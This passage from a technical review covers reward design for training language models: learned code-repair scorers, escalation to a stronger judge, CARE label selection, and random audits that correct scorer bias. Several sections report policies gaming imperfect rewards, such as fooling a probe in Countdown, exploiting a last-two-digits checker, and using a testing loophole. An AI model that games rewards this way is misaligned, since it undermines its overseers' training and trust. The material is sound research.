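The result suggests that rewarding specific replacements when training on corrections risks encouraging a policy to supply details whether or not it has stored them. Goodfire's policy could retract a claim instead, which the models in the pilot could not do.

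### Judging a program without running it

Programs also depend on something outside their text, because their behaviour shows only when someone runs them. A capable model can still often work out the result by reading, since a program's text and its environment together determine what it does. But the model can't work out the correct date of Meitner's death from a biography that gets it wrong.

Several groups have trained models to score software repairs, in which an AI agent receives a description of a bug and edits the code to fix it. The usual verifier runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired version. SWE-bench Verified is a standard collection of 500 such bugs from real projects.

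*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) compared two ways of choosing among finished repairs. The agent made 26 attempts at each problem. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the problems, while at least one of the 26 was correct for 64.4%, so a perfect chooser would have gained 30 percentage points.

The first chooser ran code. It discarded attempts that broke more of the project's existing tests than others did, then counted how many new tests, written by a second agent from the bug description, each remaining attempt passed. The other chooser was a 14-billion-parameter model that read the record of the agent's work and estimated the probability that the repair was correct. Each alone levelled off at 42% to 43%. Together they reached 51.0%, achieving more than half of the possible gain.

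The tests and the reading model had different weaknesses. Many attempts passed the same tests, so the tests often couldn't separate a correct repair from an incorrect one. The reading model gave more varied scores, but it relied partly on style and on the agent's comments about its own work, much as the Countdown probe responded to tidy formatting. The gain from combining them implies that the reading model could identify some bad repairs that passed the written tests.

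The reading model had some outside evidence, because the agent had a command line and the record includes the output it received. If the agent ran a test that failed, the failure is in the text that the scorer reads.

### When reading beats the available tests

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a larger reader with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. It can read records of up to 256,000 tokens. Its training labels came from running each project's tests, so it is a learned scorer in the sense used here. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved when each method chose among 32 attempts by two coding models.

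| Method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless (runs tests) | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE (runs tests) | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE (reads only) | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM (reads only) | 62.0% | 74.6% |

SWE-RM did better than both methods that ran tests, but those methods had to write their own tests, while the benchmark's tests decided which repairs counted as correct. The result therefore doesn't show that reading is better than running the right tests.

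Scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 labelled attempts sometimes made worse choices as the number of candidates grew, because a larger set was more likely to contain a wrong repair with an unusually high score. Selection improved up to about 25,000 labels and changed little after that, but calibration kept improving up to 100,000. SWE-RM's final AUROC was 0.77 to 0.78 on attempts by the two Qwen models. That range was computed over attempts at all 500 problems together, so part of it may come from recognising which problems are easy.

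Shum and colleagues point out that tests taken from real projects, like those that supplied the labels, are often too specific, and some are unrelated to the bug described. For example, a test might require one exact error message and reject a repair that words it differently, even though a person reading the bug report would accept the repair. A scorer trained on thousands of projects could also accept it, because most of its labels came from tests without that fault. But the benchmark also uses tests, so its results can't show how often the scorer is right when the tests are wrong.

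### Training on code scores

A scorer can improve selection and still fail as a training reward. Of two early versions, scorer A improved selection by 4.7 points and scorer B by 4.5. Training with A went smoothly, but training with B became unstable and then collapsed. A's AUROC was 0.095 higher, and its average calibration error was a third of B's.

Shum and colleagues conclude that both ranking and calibration matter for reinforcement learning. Their comparison can't show which one caused the collapse, because B was worse at both. Some calibration errors should be harmless, such as scores that are all too high by the same amount, but scores that are too high only for bad repairs can reverse the advantages.

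They then trained a coding agent with four rewards. The table gives the share of problems solved on three other code-repair test sets and on Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
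| Poorly calibrated scorer | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

On these sets, the learned scorer was about as good a reward as the tests it had learned from. On SWE-bench Verified, training with it progressed faster at first but gave weaker results late in training, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in its scores. Training with the combined reward reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone, a difference of 15 of the 500 problems.

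The combination adds SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, to a fixed amount that depends on the tests:

- 1 + score if the repair passes
- 0 + score if it fails
- −0.5 + score if the agent doesn't finish

A passing repair therefore never earns less than a failing one, whatever their scores. Suppose four attempts all pass and have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. With tests alone, every advantage is 0. With the combined reward, the average is 1.7 and the advantages are +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, so the policy can learn from differences that the tests didn't detect.

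The same thing happens when all four attempts fail, which is common on hard problems. The scorer's ratings alone then determine which failure to reinforce, and the test results do not offset its mistakes. The combination also saves no test runs, because Shum and colleagues ran the tests on every attempt.

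## Experiments that mix cheap scores with occasional expensive checks

Shum and colleagues combined a learned scorer with tests, but they ran the tests on every attempt. Mixing cheap and expensive checks saves money only if most answers skip the expensive ones. Researchers then have to decide which answers get an expensive check and how to use the results.

### Escalating uncertain cases

The obvious rule is to call the slow verifier when the scorer is unsure. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on general instruction-following in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their scorer was an 8-billion-parameter model. Their judge was the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which did not search the web but is slow because it writes out long reasoning before each verdict.

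The scorer takes two answers to the same prompt and predicts the difference between their rewards. These differences are enough for training because an answer's advantage can be its average difference from the others in its group. Comparing pairs also makes uncertainty easier to define. Adding a constant to the ratings of all answers to a prompt doesn't change their order, so two equally good scorers can rate the same answer very differently, and their disagreement wouldn't measure real uncertainty.

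A predicted difference near zero may just mean that the two answers are equally good, and a stronger judge would add little. A stronger judge is more useful when the pair is unlike the scorer's training data. Xu and colleagues therefore escalate according to distance from that data:

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of features computed from the scorer's activations, λ is a constant, and Σ is a matrix calculated from the training examples. The value of u is close to 1 for pairs like those in the training data and grows as pairs become less like them. When u is above a chosen threshold, R1 picks the better answer or declares a tie.

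A win counts as a large, fixed reward difference. If the system treats R1 as 99% certain, the difference is ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6. Suppose R1 ranks an answer above one rival, while the scorer rates it 0.5 higher than a second and 0.4 lower than a third. The answer's advantage is (4.6 + 0.5 − 0.4)/3 = 1.57, and nearly all of that comes from the one call to R1.

The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons in which style often points to the wrong answer.

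| Comparisons sent to R1 | Most uncertain sent | Random ones sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

At 26.7%, escalation gained 0.27 percentage points per 100 calls, compared with 0.17 for random selection. The advantage was larger on RewardBench, an easier set of 2,985 comparisons. There, 274 calls on uncertain pairs raised accuracy from 87.3% to 89.2%, or 0.69 points per 100 calls. Random selection needed 1,270 calls to reach 89.1%. R1 took longer on uncertain pairs, but the 274 calls still took less than half as long in total as the 1,270 random calls.

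The gains in reinforcement learning were smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers to each. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended questions graded by a language model, the policy's win rate was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the scorer alone. Sending 18.3% of the pairs to R1 raised it to 29.8%, a gain of 1.7 points for 21,363 calls. Sending a similar number of randomly chosen pairs gave 28.5%.

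These differences could be partly noise, since the published scores have no error margins. One run with 7,523 random calls ended at 26.5%, below the run without R1. No run used R1 to judge every pair, so we can't tell how much of its potential benefit escalation captured.

### Confident mistakes

Escalation can correct a mistake only if the scorer's uncertainty is high. On the hardest RM-Bench comparisons, the scorer alone was right 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Sending 44.1% of all comparisons to R1 raised this to 65.3%, compared with 78.9% when R1 judged every comparison. Some of the remaining mistakes were on pairs where the scorer's uncertainty was low.

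Sending only claims with middling scores to the slow verifier leaves a similar gap. In the invented table of Meitner claims, checking everything between 0.35 and 0.65 would catch the false date of death. It would miss the wrong journal, which scored 0.3, and the true claim about the doctorate, which scored 0.7. The verifier that Zheng and colleagues trained to search only when its confidence was low was wrong on about 15% of the claims it judged with high confidence.

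*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a low-compute judge needs well-calibrated uncertainty estimates so that the right cases are escalated. Training a judge with a suitable loss on the cases it will later assess makes it well calibrated, but judges built from general-purpose language models give unreliable uncertainty estimates. A probe trained on the verifier's verdicts starts with an advantage in calibration, but can lose it as reinforcement learning changes the policy's answers.

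Training also favours high-scoring answers, so it tends to produce more wrong answers that the probe scores highly. In the Countdown experiment, the probe's average score reached 0.99 while accuracy collapsed. A rule that ran the exact program only on answers with middling scores would have almost stopped running it by then. A rule based on distance from the training data might have kept running it, but only if the new answers produced unusual activations.

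### Buying the labels that change the update most

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) choose which problems to label by how much a correct label would change training. Their policy solves each mathematics problem several times, and a majority vote provides a label-free reward of 1 for solutions that reach the most common answer and 0 for the others. The researchers then obtain the true answer for 20% of the problems.

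Their selection rule uses the corrective advantage gap, the distance between the advantages under the true answer (A) and under the vote (Ã):

gap = √Σ(Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²

Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times, answering 12 in five attempts and 15 in three, so the majority vote is 12. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.77 for each attempt that answered 12 and −1.29 for each that answered 15. If 12 is correct, a label changes nothing and the gap is 0. If neither answer is correct, all the true advantages are 0 and the gap is 2.83. If 15 is correct, every advantage changes sign, so training on the vote would push the policy in exactly the wrong direction, and the gap is 5.66.

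Computing the gap requires the true answer, so the system estimates the gap with the help of two small classifiers. Both take as input the policy's activations, the lengths of its solutions and how its results split. One estimates the chance that the vote is right. The policy trains on the vote for the problems where this chance is highest, with less weight on the less certain ones. The system uses the other classifier to predict the gap for the remaining problems, obtains labels for those with the largest predicted gaps, and drops the rest.

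Wang and colleagues call this method CARE. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Training signal | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Vote, with a random 20% labelled | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Vote, with labels chosen by true gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
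| CARE, with 20% labelled | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All labelled | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE closed 55% to 88% of the difference between training on the vote alone and training on all the labels. With 40% of problems labelled, the smallest model did as well as it did with all of them labelled. Labelling a random 20% of problems hardly helped, because wrong votes on the rest still influenced training. In the vote-only runs, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed as training reinforced the policy's mistakes.

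Much of CARE's advantage seems to come from dropping doubtful problems. When Wang and colleagues removed the unlabelled problems from the competing methods, they all improved, and CARE then beat most but apparently not all of them. It also mattered which doubtful problems were labelled, since choosing them at random lowered CARE's accuracy.

The savings would be smaller with a verifier that searches the web, because each of 16 biographies would have to be verified separately, while the true answer to a mathematics problem is enough to score every solution in the group. CARE also never requests labels for problems on which it accepts the vote, so it can miss confident mistakes too.

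### Correcting the reward with random audits

Random checks can catch confident mistakes because every answer has a chance of selection. They can also correct the reward. Let g be the scorer's reward for an answer and V the reward that the expensive verifier would give it. A laboratory buys V with probability p, and z is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected reward is

g + (z/p)(V − g)

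The average of z is p, so the second term averages V − g and the whole expression averages V. This holds for any g, however inaccurate the scorer is. The correction adds noise, however. The variance of z is p(1 − p), so the added variance is

(V − g)² · p(1 − p)/p² = (V − g)²(1 − p)/p

In the Meitner example, the probe gave the claim about *Science* a 0.3 chance of being unsupported, so g = 0.7. The claim is false, so V = 0. With p = 0.05, the claim gets a reward of 0.7 in the 95% of cases when nobody checks it, and 0.7 + 20 × (0 − 0.7) = −13.3 in the other 5%. The average reward is 0.665 − 0.665 = 0, which equals V. But the average squared error rises from 0.49 to 9.3, a factor of (1 − p)/p = 19.

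At Goodfire's search price, checking all 32,768 attempts in an update would cost $1,147, and auditing 5% of them would cost about $57.

The scorer still helps, because more accurate scores need smaller corrections. Suppose half of the answers should get a reward of 1 and half should get 0, and the scorer's mean squared error is 0.086, as in the earlier example with 1,000 claims. The corrected reward then has a variance of 0.25 + 19 × 0.086 = 1.88. Using only the audited answers is equivalent to a variance of 0.25/0.05 = 5. Without the scorer, estimating a batch's average reward equally well would therefore take about 2.7 times as many verdicts.

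The audit probability can also vary between answers, as long as it is known and never zero. A laboratory could audit 32% of the most uncertain tenth of answers and 2% of the rest, for an overall rate of 5%. This would concentrate the checks on uncertain answers while still catching some confident mistakes. Each correction to a confident score would have a weight of 50, because only one in 50 of those answers is audited, so this works best if confident scores usually have small errors.

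### What breaks the guarantee

Subtracting a group's average reward preserves the guarantee, up to a constant factor, but clipping the rewards does not. If the training software clips rewards to between 0 and 1, the −13.3 becomes 0. The average reward for the false claim is then 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, so the audits remove almost none of the error. Goodfire's reward rule also limits scores to a fixed range, so a laboratory would have to apply that rule to the score and the verdict separately before making the correction.

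Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, also breaks the guarantee. Suppose 32 attempts all have the same score, and the only audit in the group finds that one score was too high. The audited attempt gets a normalised advantage of −√31, or −5.57, whether the error was 0.7 or 0.07, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the correction. Optimisers that rescale the update, such as Adam, can distort it further.

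Even when the guarantee holds, the corrected reward matches the verifier on average, including any regular mistakes the verifier makes.

Audits can also be used to monitor how far the scores have drifted from the verdicts, by averaging V − g over the audited answers. With 1,638 audits per update and a mean squared error of 0.086, that average has a standard error of about 0.007. In the Countdown run that started from the program-trained model, the probe's average was already 0.16 above the program's after 40 steps, a gap that would be obvious from one update's audits.

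### An experiment with audits

Moya and colleagues audited a random share of the accepted answers on their digit-replacement task, in which the checker looks only at the last two digits. They used the errors they found to estimate which change in the policy's weights would make accepted errors more common, then subtracted a multiple of that change from the ordinary update. With exact gradients and a multiple of 1, this is the same as using the corrected reward.

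Correct and incorrect answers depend on the same weights, so suppressing errors can also suppress correct answers. The main version of the method therefore removes any part of the correction that would change how fast the acceptance rate rises. If the acceptance rate keeps rising while accepted errors become rarer, correct answers must become more common. This argument assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer.

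At the start of reinforcement learning, 30.5% of test answers were correct. Ordinary GRPO reduced this to 2.2%, while auditing every accepted answer raised it to 97.2% with 293 audits per run. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers raised it to 95.2% with 72 audits per run. All figures are averages over five runs.

The simpler version, which subtracts the whole correction, did at least as well by the end, getting 96.1% to 98.4% correct depending on the audit rate. But it learned more slowly. With full auditing, it answered 65.6% of a separate set of prompts correctly after five rounds, compared with 85.0% for the main version.

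The error was easy to find because accepted errors made up 39% of the initial answers. If an error appeared in only 1% of answers, 72 audits would probably miss it or find it once, while 1,638 audits would find about 16 cases. The audits also provided exact labels, which a web search can't always do. Moya and colleagues rescaled every correction to match the size of the ordinary update, so the experiment tested the correction's direction but not whether its size was right on average.

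Randomly choosing new answers to audit also matters. In a simulation with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues audited the same fixed set of answers throughout training. When that set covered only a small share of the accepted errors, errors remained common.

### Limiting the probe's influence

Yeung and Ramaswamy kept using the exact program to compute the reward in Countdown and gave the probe a smaller role. They designed three ways to do this and tested two, each in a single 100-step training run. Ordinary training with the program reached 58.3% on the first answer in each response.

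| Role of the probe | Effect on training | First-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Other answers' scores replace the group average | Not tested |
| Multiplier | Reward = program's score × probe's score | 61.1% |
| Filter | Only the four highest-scoring answers of eight count | 59.8% |

Probe scores can also serve as a baseline. An answer's advantage is then its true reward minus the average probe score of the other answers in its group. The policy can't gain by fooling the probe, because an answer's own probe score doesn't affect its advantage. The expected update is the same as in ordinary training, so this method could at best reduce noise. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for it but ran no comparison.

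**Multiplier.** The program multiplies the probe score by 1 for a correct equation and by 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format, so no wrong answer can earn more than 0.1. Training collapsed with the probe alone but not with the multiplier. However, a correct answer with a probe score of 0.05 earns 0.05, less than the 0.099 earned by a correctly formatted wrong answer with a score of 0.99. The additive reward of Shum and colleagues rules out such reversals.

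**Filter.** The policy writes eight answers, and the four with the lowest probe scores have no effect on the update. Filtering halved the average number of answer blocks per response, from 1.83 to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the new style as committing early and getting it right. With an average of 0.91, at least 9% of responses contained no answer block.

The accuracy gains of 2.8 and 1.5 points were not statistically significant. They look significant if all 8,000 test answers are treated as independent, but the answers came from only 500 puzzles, with 16 answers each. With one answer per puzzle, the multiplier's gain has a p-value of about 0.18. The tests also don't account for differences between training runs.

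None of these arrangements was designed to reduce the number of slow checks. The baseline and the multiplier need the true reward for every answer. The filter could halve the number of checks if the laboratory skipped checking the four discarded answers and calculated the group's average from the other four.

### Retraining the scorer during the run

New verdicts on the policy's current answers could keep the scorer up to date. CARE trains its two classifiers on the new labels after every round. Wang and colleagues report no run with frozen classifiers, so it is unknown how much the updates contribute. Xu and colleagues suggest training their scorer on R1's verdicts but leave this for future work.

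The most direct evidence comes from Wong and colleagues' programming experiments. They trained a probe on outputs from three failed runs, and it suppressed use of the testing loophole when they repeated those runs. But they retrained the probe between runs and restarted each policy from scratch. Retraining during a run is harder to assess, because the policy may already have learned bad behavior and the reward changes while the policy is learning.

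Random audits would supply suitable training data for the scorer without extra searches. Over 300 updates of Goodfire's size, auditing at a 5% rate would produce 491,520 verdicts, more than three-quarters of the number used to train the original reward probes. Labels from escalation are less suitable because they include few of the scorer's confident mistakes, which are the most important ones to correct.

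Retraining can also undermine the audit correction. If the scorer trains on a batch's verdicts before scoring that batch, its errors will be unusually small on the audited answers, and the correction based on them will be too weak for the other answers. The laboratory therefore has to score each batch before using its verdicts for retraining.
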